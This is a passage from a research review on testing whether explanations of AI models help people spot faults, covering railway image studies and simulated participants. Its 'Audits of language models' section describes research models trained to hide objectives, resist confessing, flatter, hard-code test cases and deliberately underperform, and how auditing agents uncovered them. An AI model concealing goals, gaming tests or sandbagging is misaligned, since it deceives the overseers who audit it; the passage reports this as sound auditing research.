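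The doubt also led non-experts to reject more of the AI's correct answers. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they were 26 percentage points less likely to switch to its answer if the photographs did not match. They did not become significantly better at resisting its wrong answers. Their overall accuracy was 36.7% with mismatched photographs and 49.3% with matching ones. The difference was smaller for written descriptions, with 42.9% accuracy when they were mismatched and 48.8% when they matched.

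Baer and colleagues point out that such studies measure how well people do a task with an AI, so the effects could come from changes in trust rather than understanding of the model. The same caution applies to a study by Cabitza and Natali (2024), which paired correct AI advice with misleading explanations in logic puzzles and found that the explanations influenced people. They call this the "XAI halo effect".

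False explanations may be most dangerous when they are well written. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. People found explanations with invalid logic less credible, so they could detect some faults. But a logically valid explanation can still misrepresent the model, and checking its logic would not reveal that.

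### Audits of language models

Researchers have also started to plant faults in language models and ask investigators to find them. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from the system that graded it, and to conceal this objective. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Four teams are too few to estimate how often investigators would find such an objective.

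Sheshadri and colleagues also describe an audit that failed. In a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests. Audits by people are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer cannot search for it again.

*AuditBench* therefore uses an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of their versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

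The researchers checked that the behaviours had taken hold by testing each model in 50 situations designed to bring its behaviour out. All 56 models showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did. They also measured how often the models admitted their behaviour when asked, because a model that confesses makes the test too easy.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It could chat with the model it was auditing and, in most versions of the experiment, use one additional tool. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. Each audit ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

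| What the agent could use | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and the model's continuations of many pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, and answers whose opening words were chosen for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, and summaries from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and answers altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

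The three best tools use a second AI to write many different prompts and show the agent how the model responds, so they are not explanations in the usual sense. Having the model write user messages, for example, helped expose a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The model invented users who said they worked there, so the agent tested how the model treated people from different companies.

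Tools that examine the inside of the model are closer to explanations, and their results were mixed. On models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the agent did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with the tools than with chat alone.

Individual results can look much better than these averages. On the models that opposed AI regulation and were among the easier ones to audit, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which identified features related to regulation and criticism of governments. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could see the model's continuations of many pieces of text. An explanation can therefore be better than none and still be less useful than testing the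 model more thoroughly.

Sometimes the explanation contained the clue and the agent missed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. Its sparse autoencoder features included one for the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An induced-error test can therefore fail because of the investigator rather than the explanation. Giving the same explanation to several investigators would help show which one caused the failure.

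The audits provide much less evidence about false alarms. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right, so its false-alarm rate cannot be calculated. Some tools clearly misled the agent. For example, models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The researchers could measure the problem by including the original Llama among the audited models and counting how often the agent reported one of the 14 behaviours in it.

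### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, fairly readable part of it, whereas natural faults may be more spread out. Adebayo and colleagues left out models with spurious scores between 0.1 and 0.85, although a real model might well rely on a hospital tag only some of the time.

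Researchers can learn more from failing to find a planted fault than from finding one. Suppose an editor plants ten misspellings in a manuscript, and a proofreader catches eight of them and 40 others. If the planted misspellings were as hard to spot as the natural ones, the proofreader caught about 80% of both, so the manuscript had about 50 natural misspellings and about ten of those remain. If the planted ones were easier to spot, more than ten remain, and nobody can say how many. Finding the planted faults in a model therefore doesn't show that it has no natural ones. But people who cannot find a planted cue that decides almost every answer are unlikely to find a weaker cue of the same kind.

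Researchers can also vary the difficulty. For example, they might put the logo on 60%, 80% or 100% of the dangerous photographs and see how detection changes. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even though both groups had the same 14 behaviours. A single success rate for a tool would therefore mean little without a description of how the researchers planted the fault.

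Some planted errors can be found without the understanding they are meant to test. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, discusses planting errors in physics papers to see whether AI systems can find them. A system can detect a flipped plus or minus sign by checking the algebra, without understanding the physics. Abram recommends errors that are mathematically consistent but physically wrong. Similarly, a swapped heatmap that highlights an empty patch of sky is obviously odd, so a much better test is a false heatmap that highlights something plausible, such as the person when the model used the embankment.

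People also search differently when they know there is something to find. Abram compares telling a system that a paper contains an error with asking it to review the paper. The review is more realistic and much harder, because the system must judge whether to flag anything at all. The agent in *AuditBench* was told to look for a planted behaviour, so its success rates may be higher than they would be in a routine check. Including clean models and not revealing how many there are reduces this problem, but people who know they are taking part in a test will probably still be more alert than usual.

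An investigator may also find a real flaw that nobody planted. Abram notes that automatic scoring would count this as a false alarm, penalizing the ability the test is supposed to measure. Sheshadri and colleagues have the same problem because they did not remove Llama's existing quirks.

Clean models do not solve this, since they may share a natural flaw with the faulty ones. If both railway models rely partly on the embankment, a careful participant might flag both, and the researcher would conclude that the participant can't tell them apart. This is another reason to ask people what they think is wrong. The researcher can then check unexpected answers by experiment, for instance by editing the embankment out of some photographs to see whether the output changes. If it does, the participant has found a real flaw, and the answer should not count as a false alarm.

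An explanation that helps people find one fault may not help them find another. Heatmaps that showed the hospital tag were of little use for the blurred background. In *AuditBench*, summaries from the automated testing program raised the number of successful audits from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that deferred to users even when the users were wrong. But for models that withheld information to protect animals, the number fell from 60 to 37. Averaging these results would hide the difference, so researchers should report each fault separately. Testing more kinds of fault helps, especially ones that have occurred in real systems, but researchers can only plant faults that somebody has already thought of.

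## Do people notice a flawed concept when it is shown through similar images?

In two experiments, people saw a railway photograph, a simulated AI's answer ("dangerous" or "not dangerous") and five example images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Some sets of examples were chosen to imply that the AI had a poor concept of danger. People rated the AI lower when the examples lacked something that matters for danger, but generally not when the examples suggested that it relied on something irrelevant.

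Both experiments are part of XRAISE, a project that Germany's Federal Railway Authority is funding from 2024 to 2026. According to TU Dresden (2023), the project aims to use explanations to improve safety assessments of AI, so it matters in practice whether an assessor could spot a bad model from such explanations.

### Exact matches, generalizations and mistakes

Müller asked 33 people from a university's participant pool to judge 60 photographs of people near railway tracks. The photographs came from five railway datasets, including *RailGoerl24* (2025), which contains 12,205 camera frames of scenes played by actors at a railway test centre.

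Participants first said whether the AI's answer was right. They then saw the five snippets, under a heading that described them as what the AI had seen, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. Finally, they wrote a short label for what the AI had seen and a reason for their rating. The table describes the snippets for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks and gives the mean ratings across all photographs.

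| Kind of examples | What the five snippets showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalization | People doing various things on the tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, without any relation to tracks | 31.9 |

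People rated generalizations 8 points below exact matches and about the same as wrong actions. They gave much lower ratings when the examples got the relation to the tracks wrong. Müller had expected generalizations to do as well as exact matches, because an AI that groups everyone on the tracks together, whatever they are doing, seems to have learned what makes these scenes dangerous.

Whether participants agreed with the AI's answer also had a large effect. When the AI said "dangerous" and participants agreed, the average rating was 90.8 with exact matches and 44.3 with irrelevant examples. When they disagreed, exact matches averaged only 40.7. So an AI that seemed to recognize danger by people's clothes was rated slightly higher when participants agreed with it than an AI with exact matches was when they disagreed.

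### What participants wrote

Participants mentioned the examples in 87.7% of their reasons and the AI's answer in 74.4%. They mentioned the relation to the tracks more often than any other feature (12.9%), and actions in only 4.5%. In 7.2% of reasons they complained that the examples were imprecise, and in 4.2% they commented, usually critically, on how much the snippets differed from each other. Nobody complained that the examples were too precise. Some people lowered their rating because the photograph showed a man and the snippets included women or children.

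Müller considers three explanations for the preference for exact matches. People may not have noticed the actions, which they mentioned in only 39% of their labels. They may have assumed that the AI was supposed to find similar images, so that more similarity was always better. Or the exact matches, which already varied in clothing and location, may have been as general as people wanted. The complaints about differences between snippets count against the first explanation. The second seems the most likely, because the heading on the screen encouraged people to treat the snippets as what the AI saw in this particular photograph, so any difference would look like a mistake.

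The labels also work almost like a scored test, because Müller knew what the five snippets in each irrelevant set had in common, such as jeans, umbrellas or sunglasses. Participants mentioned such a surface feature in only 41.9% of their labels for these sets, and some wrote just "person" or "man". They may have noticed more than they put into a short label. Still, the low ratings show that people could tell something was wrong with these examples, often without naming what the AI had supposedly used.

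### When the background stays the same

Müller and Klausing tested a less obvious flaw. Their 59 participants each rated the AI in 128 trials. The trials varied four features of the examples: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, their action and the background. For each feature, either all five examples matched the photograph or only two or three did. All the photographs came from a railway testing facility, and the differences between backgrounds had no bearing on danger.

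| Feature | Rating when all five matched | Rating when two or three matched | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The first three differences were statistically significant and the last was not. If people had treated a repeated background as a warning, the last difference would have been negative. Participants had been told in the instructions that examples can be too similar, and that this raises doubts about whether the AI will recognize other images.

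An average near zero could result from two groups with opposite preferences, so Müller and Klausing looked at each person's ratings. For 40 of the 59 participants, ratings for the two background conditions differed by less than five points. Fourteen preferred the background to stay the same, and five preferred it to vary.

Even those five may not have spotted the flaw. Each of a person's two averages came from 64 ratings. If a person's ratings had a standard deviation of 15 points, about two of 59 people with no real preference would pass the five-point mark in each direction by chance. With a standard deviation of 25 points, about eight would.

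In some conditions, people preferred the flawed examples. When the distance between the pictured person and the tracks varied, people gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. This preference was clearest when the examples kept the action the same but varied both distance and direction. A model that had learned to recognize a place instead of the danger could produce examples like these. Müller and Klausing conclude that people were indifferent when the AI used the background in addition to relevant features, and rewarded it when it used the background instead of those features.

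The evidence for indifference is stronger than the evidence for reward. Two of the interactions behind the conclusion about reward only just reached significance (p = 0.046 and p = 0.039). An analysis with five factors (the four features and whether people agreed with the AI) tests 31 effects, so one or two should look significant by chance.

### The inference people needed to make

To mark the AI down for a repeated background, a participant had to notice the repetition, infer that the AI relied on the background, and decide that this was a bad way to recognize danger.

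The inference depends on how common the background is in the dataset. Suppose the AI ignores backgrounds, so that its five examples are in effect random in this respect. If a quarter of the dataset has the same background as the photograph, the probability that all five examples share it is

$$0.25^5 \approx 0.001$$

A repeated background would then be strong evidence that the AI uses it. But if 90% of the dataset has that background, the probability is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, and the repetition is very weak evidence. Participants saw other backgrounds in other trials, which gave them some reason to find the repetition suspicious, but they had to work this out for themselves.

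Müller and Klausing suspect that people answered whether the background matters for danger, which is an easier question than whether the AI used it. The background doesn't matter for danger, so people would have ignored it. Müller and Klausing describe an earlier experiment in which people did something similar. Participants knew that an AI was designed only to detect people and could not judge danger, yet they rated it lower when the people it missed were in danger.

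This explanation fits the results well, but there are others. People who explain something with examples often keep unimportant details the same so that the important difference stands out, as in a near miss. Participants may have thought the AI was doing this too. Müller and Klausing did find that direction affected ratings more when the background stayed the same, though they call this interpretation highly speculative. Some participants may also have recognized the flaw and still given a high rating, because they were asked how well the AI had done its job and its answer was right.

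### What ratings and a simulated AI leave open

A rating cannot show which of these things happened. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues argue that ratings are an indirect measure, because using them assumes people know what information they need, and that it is better to test how well people do a task. In their experiments, people's ratings of highlighted image regions agreed with how well people could classify images from those regions. This agreement may not extend to ratings of what a model relied on, because people can't judge that from experience the way they can judge whether they recognize a scene.

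Simulating the AI gave the researchers control over every feature, but the AI seemed to rely on the background in half the trials and ignore it in the rest. A real model with this flaw would probably show it more consistently, giving people more chances to notice it. But real examples would rarely repeat a background exactly. Müller and Klausing suggest that the examples might instead all come from rural areas or all show sunny weather, which is much harder to spot.

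Both experiments also used still images and people without railway expertise. Railway experts know more about danger, but they don't necessarily agree about it.

### How train drivers disagree

In *Beyond object identification*, 33 train drivers rated the danger in 15 images from 1 to 10 and explained their answers. The average ratings ranged from 1.9 for people waiting on a platform to 8.1 for a tree lying across the tracks. The researchers did not analyse these ratings further, because a still image doesn't show how fast the train is going. Any image could get any rating, depending on what the driver assumed. The study doesn't measure how often drivers disagree, but the interviews show some of the reasons they do.

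Several drivers were more concerned about a car approaching a level crossing than about one already on the tracks, which did not worry them because it would be gone before the train arrived. Some drivers took a small yellow object on a rail for a brake shoe that could derail the train, while one thought it might be a detonator placed there to warn of a broken-down train ahead. Some concentrated on people's actions and others on what people might be thinking. The number of points drivers made about an image ranged from 3 to 68, and more experienced drivers did not make more on average.

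This disagreement matters less for an induced-error test, because two drivers can disagree about whether a person is in danger and still both be right that the model relied on the background.

However, the background can be important information to a driver. One driver said that a person in the woods would be alarming unless a popular hiking trail ran beside the tracks. A test for drivers would therefore need a cue that they agree is meaningless, such as a mark left by one camera. Drivers might be stricter than novices about wrong actions, since they pay close attention to what people are doing. But they might be just as likely to judge the examples by what matters for danger, because they have more knowledge.

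### Experts and a scored detection task

A better version of these experiments would ask experts about each step separately. After seeing several sets of examples from one model, they could say what the examples have in common, predict whether the model's answer would change if the same person stood in front of a different background, and say whether it should change. The researcher could score the first two answers against the planted fault. The third would show whether experts recognize the fault as a problem. Including models that ignore the background would show whether experts report a fault that isn't there.

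Researchers can build suitable models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents 130 object-recognition models with 18 kinds of built-in reliance on features such as colour or background. Researchers can adjust the strength of the reliance, so they could test how strong it must be before people notice. These models recognize objects, so a railway study would need new ones that recognize danger.

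Existing user studies use other parts of the design. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants look at the ten image patches that best represent each concept of a real model and mark concepts that don't focus on the right object. Marking concepts is closer to a detection task than giving a rating is. But the instructions tell participants which concepts the model uses and warn them about backgrounds such as snow behind wolves. Participants only have to judge whether a concept is relevant, so they don't need to make the inference that people seem to have struggled with in the railway experiment.

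*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a study in which experts worked with a real model trained on skin photographs. The model was right about 70% of the cases they saw. Its mistakes arose naturally, so the study did not test whether experts could find a planted fault.

People may find errors easier to notice when the explanation names the concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested a model that detects named concepts and uses them to choose a label. When the label was correct but some concepts were wrong, people who could not correct the concepts became less likely to follow the model. Each wrong concept multiplied their odds of answering correctly by 0.72. Someone who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would be right about 74% of the time with one wrong concept and 67%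 with two. People who could correct the concepts showed almost no such effect. The analysis was exploratory and the difference between the groups was only just statistically significant, but the results suggest that people react to visible errors in an explanation even when the model's answer is right.

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) went beyond still images and simulated AI in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. They used concept-based explanations on a real self-driving car and report that the explanations helped the driver predict what the car would do. A railway study could also use moving scenes, but it would still have to ask people about the model's reasons as well as its behaviour.

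## Replacing participants with cognitive models and language models

Testing railway explanations properly would take many hours of train drivers' time, and every new version of an explanation would need a new group of drivers. Colin and colleagues needed 1,150 people to compare six kinds of heatmap on three tasks. Researchers have therefore started to simulate participants with programs that receive what a person would see and answer in their place.

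Researchers have reasons besides cost to replace participants with models. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) argue in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that without a theory of how people interpret explanations, researchers have to test each method and application separately and cannot tell how far a result generalizes. A theory that predicts what people will conclude from a particular explanation could also identify misleading explanations before anyone relies on them.

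### Predicting how people read a heatmap

In Yang and colleagues' theory, people first expect an AI to decide as they would. When they see a heatmap, they compare it with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. The closer it is to their own heatmap for an answer, the more they believe that the AI gave that answer. Bayes' rule combines the two steps:

$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

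Here $x$ is the photograph, $e$ is the heatmap and $c$ is a possible answer. $P(c \mid x)$ is how likely the person thought answer $c$ was before seeing the heatmap. The other term depends on the heatmap $e^P_c$ that people would draw for that answer:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big(-\lambda\,[1 - \text{sim}(e, e^P_c)]\big)$$

The similarity is 1 if the two heatmaps highlight the same areas in the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap. As in the exemplar formula, the exponential comes from Shepard's law of generalization. The constant $\lambda$, the only number researchers have to fit, sets how steeply the value falls as the heatmaps become less alike.

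Suppose someone looking at the railway photograph is 80% sure that the AI answered "dangerous" and not "safe". The heatmap highlights the embankment. Its similarity to the heatmap this person would draw is 0.2 for "dangerous" and 0.7 for "safe". If $\lambda$ is 4, the heatmap fits "safe" better by a factor of $e^{4 \times 0.5}$, or about 7.4, and the person's belief in "dangerous" falls to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 7.4} \approx 0.35$$

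If the AI did answer "dangerous" because of the embankment, the heatmap is faithful but has led the person viewing it to the wrong prediction. A heatmap that only traced the outline of the person in the image would have made the viewer more confident in the prediction, regardless of what the AI had used.

Yang and colleagues preregistered their test by publishing their hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They used 89 photographs and an image classifier that classified 30 of them correctly. For each photograph, participants chose whether the classifier had given the correct label or a plausible wrong one. After exclusions, 41 people did this without heatmaps and 46 did it with heatmaps. The answers given without heatmaps provided the starting beliefs. Other participants marked the regions they thought important, 65 for the correct labels and 72 for the wrong ones.

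Without heatmaps, people expected the classifier to be right 73% of the time. Heatmaps made their predictions about 14 percentage points more accurate when the classifier was wrong, and about 3 points less accurate when it was right. The theory predicted a gain of 12 points and a loss of 2, although its formula doesn't include whether the classifier was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, the heatmap made people's predictions worse.

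All six preregistered hypotheses held. The theory's predictions for individual photographs also had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's accuracy, but this analysis was not preregistered. Part of the correlation must come from the starting beliefs, since two groups of people looking at the same photographs will tend to agree even if the heatmaps have no effect. The preregistered comparisons are better evidence. The theory predicted people's answers significantly better than the starting beliefs alone did, so including the comparison of heatmaps improved the predictions. It also did slightly better than a version that compared heatmaps pixel by pixel (p = 0.02). Its advantage over a version without the exponential is weaker evidence, because the replacement curve treats similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 alike, which nobody would expect people to do.

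To use the theory, researchers still need participants to draw the heatmaps for each photograph and label, but can then reuse the drawings to screen any number of heatmap methods on the same photographs.

### Modelling people's strategies

People may also use the same explanation in different ways. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied this in *CoAX*, using tables of numbers instead of photographs. In one task, people predicted whether an AI would rate a wine as high or low quality from five measurements, such as alcohol and pH. Some people saw importance scores, which show how much each measurement mattered. Others saw attributions, which also show whether each measurement counted towards a high or low rating.

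The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud while doing such tasks, and identified four strategies:

- **Sensitive features:** decide which measurements matter in general and ignore the others, along with any explanation.
- **Salient features:** look at the measurements with the highest scores for this wine and recall wines with similar values.
- **Attribution sum:** add up the evidence for each answer, guessing which answer each measurement favours if the explanation doesn't show it.
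- **Importance categorization:** look for patterns in the scores alone, for example by guessing one type whenever vinegar taint matters more than alcohol. This is a mistake, because how much a measurement matters also depends on its value.

They then wrote a program for each strategy. The programs compare new cases with remembered ones using the exemplar formula, except that memories fade. A case seen four times as long ago counts half as much, and the programs drop the weakest memories.

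To test the programs, they recruited 335 people online and used three datasets: wines, forests and incomes. For each block of 18 predictions, they chose the strategy and settings that best fitted the person's answers. They compared the result, which they call CoAX, with three ordinary machine learning models: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a small neural network. The table shows the average error per answer and a second score that adds a penalty for every adjustable setting. Lower values are better for both measures.

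| Explanation | Error: CoAX | Error: best alternative | With penalty: CoAX | With penalty: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.58 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| Importance | 0.38 | 0.59 | 25.8 | 27.0 |
| Attribution | 0.31 | 0.43 | 25.7 | 21.3 |

An error of 0.31 means that CoAX typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of about 73%, while an error of 0.43 corresponds to about 65%. Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that CoAX fits people better than the alternatives. The penalized scores support this only weakly in the importance-score and no-explanation conditions, and they contradict it in the attribution condition, where both the neural network and the nearest-neighbour model did better. Part of CoAX's advantage may therefore come from having more settings to adjust. A stronger test would be to fit CoAX to a person's first session and predict their answers in the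 second.

Simulated groups closely matched people's average accuracy, with a correlation of 0.988. But the simulated participants' settings and mix of strategies came from those same people, so the match shows little about how well CoAX would predict a new group.

The fitted strategies are more useful for finding out why an explanation fails. When people could see importance scores, 37% to 39% of the blocks fitted the attribution-sum strategy, which was the most accurate. Another 22% to 35% fitted the sensitive-features strategy, so people in those blocks were apparently ignoring the explanation. A designer might respond by teaching people how to use the scores, which would make no sense if the scores themselves were the problem.

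When people could see attributions, everyone used the attribution-sum strategy except those who seemed to be guessing. Attributions largely add up to the AI's answer, so people can use this strategy to work out the answer without learning anything about the AI. When the same people predicted the AI's answers without seeing attributions, only 32% to 65% still seemed to use the strategy.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues also used CoAX for experiments that would be expensive with people. They simulated 100 participants per condition and varied the number of training cases, the number of measurements and the attribution method. In the wine task, adding measurements made simulated participants less accurate when they had no explanation but more accurate when they had attributions. The researchers present such results as hypotheses for studies with people. This caution is sensible because someone given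 nine measurements might use a strategy that none of the 20 students needed with five measurements.

### Training agents to do the task

An older approach comes from *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022). They trained a separate machine learning model, or agent, for each type of explanation, without trying to imitate human reasoning. Each agent received the information a participant would get and learned from examples with the right answers. Its accuracy on new cases shows how much useful information the explanation contains.

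The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which the human results came from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second was to predict whether the model's output would rise if a particular feature increased. The third was an induced-error test, in which the researchers had replaced some ages in the training data with the average age. They tested about 20 people per explanation on each of the last two tasks.

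LIME and SHAP are popular feature attribution methods, Anchors explains decisions with short rules, and a GAM is a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the agents that received the most data.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| | Anchors | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
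| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| Detect the planted fault | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | Model's output only | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The explanations that helped agents most also helped people most, including on the third task, where LIME went from best to nearly useless. But the agents were 12 to 36 percentage points more accurate than people, and small differences between agents didn't reliably carry over to people. For example, on the second task, agents did worst without an explanation, while people did slightly better without one than with SHAP or a GAM.

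Chen and colleagues recommend using agents to choose which explanations to test on people. Agents are probably better at ruling explanations out than at approving them. If an agent can't do the task after 1,000 examples, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information, and people will fail too unless they can fill the gap with their own knowledge. If the agent succeeds, the explanation contains the necessary information, but people may not find it.

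Researchers still use trained agents in place of participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one agent per type of explanation and treats the link between agents' scores and an explanation's usefulness to people as established. It also gives the agents explanations of the test cases. The similar-case test leaves these out because they can give away the answer.

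### Language models as participants

Language models need no training for each task, because researchers can give them much the same instructions as they give people. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used language models to compare concept-based explanations of text classifiers. One classifier sorted short biographies by profession. An explanation might attribute the answer "surgeon" to a concept whose most typical words are "surgery", "operation" and "scalpel".

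The language model first receives a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each profession. It then receives example biographies with the classifier's answers, sometimes with the concepts that mattered in each one. Finally, it predicts the classifier's answers for new biographies without explanations. As in forward simulation with people, the score is the percentage of predictions that match the classifier's answers.

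Poché and colleagues ran the same procedure without explanations as a control. As a second control, they treated the classifier's raw internal units as the concepts, to see whether extracting concepts was worthwhile. They also ran versions that hid the names of the classes, so that "surgeon" became "Class_0". Explanations clearly helped when the names were hidden, but made no detectable difference when the language model, GPT-4o-mini, could see them, probably because it then classified the texts itself and ignored the concepts.

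The experiment covered 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanations and other settings, and cost about seven dollars. The table shows how often each of four ways of extracting concepts beat having no explanation, counting a tie as half a win.

| Method of extracting concepts | Wins against no explanation |
|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorization | 65% |
| Sparse autoencoders | 57% |
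| Principal component analysis | 47% |
| Singular value decomposition | 44% |

The last two methods were therefore slightly worse than having no explanation. The raw units won 53% of the time, so extracting concepts helped only with some methods. The results also varied between datasets. For one set of film reviews, having no explanation ranked second overall.

Poché and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with two other language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. All three models ranked matrix factorization first and put the last two methods in the table among the bottom three. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one language model. The researchers did not test people, and they acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods similarly.

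### When the simulator knows or notices more

A simulator can succeed by using information that people would miss. ConSim's prompts averaged about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and a language model can use all of them at once. A person would have forgotten some of the examples by the final phase. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, people had trouble recognizing the relevant concepts when there were 32 to consider. A long, detailed explanation could therefore score higher with a language model than with the people it is meant for.

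A more capable simulator can also make explanations look less useful. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and two language models to predict how another language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. The explanations helped the people and both language models. On average, they raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15. The stronger one gained less because it already predicted well without them. Two researchers who tested the same explanations, each with a different one of these simulators, could therefore report benefits that differ by a factor of two.

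Prior knowledge causes a similar problem on real-world data. A language model may have been trained on the test data, or have learned enough about the subject to do the task without the explanation. Hiding the class names only partly prevents it from using this knowledge. A language model that is shown a few biographies mentioning scalpels could infer that "Class_0" means surgeons and then use everything else it has learned about them. People could do this too, but their prior knowledge differs from a language model's.

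Invented data avoid the problem more completely. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) wanted to rerun a study in which people learned to predict whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit. The formula for blood alcohol is well known, so they replaced it with a made-up rule about features called "x1", "x2" and so on. Like Muggleton and colleagues' invented chemistry, this has the drawback that the researcher must know the rule.

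### Comparing simulators with people

The most direct way to check a simulator is to give it a task that people have already done. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) did this with a study of two types of explanation for an AI's judgements about alcohol limits and chemical safety. Participants had rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the AI's answers and said how confident they felt. The best two of seven language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

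Poché and colleagues cite this study as evidence that language models' results tend to agree with people's. It gives that claim only limited support, because it compared just two types of explanation, neither of them concept-based. Also, only the best models reached six out of nine, and a researcher without data from people would not know which models those were.

Kenny and colleagues ran a much broader check, with 14 language models and five published studies of people. They measured the rank correlation between the language models' and the people's rankings of the explanations, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. For the loan study, they instead measured whether the language models, like people, were less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes.

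| What participants did | Explanations compared | Average correlation | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve a diabetes classifier | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Learn a rule from examples | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Predict incomes with an AI's help | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Rate recommended films | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Rate plans for getting a loan | n/a | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

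The results are encouraging but less precise than they look. Three explanations can be ranked in only six ways, and three of those correlate positively with any given order, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get a positive correlation half the time. The best evidence from the three-way comparisons comes from the rule-learning study, where eight of the 14 models exactly reproduced the human order. About two would be expected to do so by chance.

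The order found with people is also uncertain. In the rule-learning study, people's average accuracy was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0% with the three types of explanation, so another group of people might well have produced a different order. Kenny and colleagues' margins of error don't account for this. They found that more language models agreed with people when the difference between two explanations was larger, so simulators are most reliable when even a small study of people would give a clear answer.

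More capable models were not always better substitutes. GPT-5 mini had the highest average correlation, 0.88, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.71. Kenny and colleagues excluded a second version of the income study, which used biographies, from their main results because the language models were already so accurate that explanations could help them only slightly.

They also tested whether a language model might have memorized the published results. When they asked GPT-4o for the average ratings in the film study, its answers correlated only 0.21 with the real ones. They note that this doesn't rule out memorization, because results that a model can't reproduce could still influence its answers.

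In most cases, the simulated participants did not do exactly the same task as the people. The original materials for some studies no longer exist, so Kenny and colleagues reconstructed them. They also turned feature attributions into text. None of the five studies used heatmaps on photographs or sets of similar images. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulated participants alongside studies with people, not instead of them. In research on AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compares simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and describes the simulated users as unreliable proxies.

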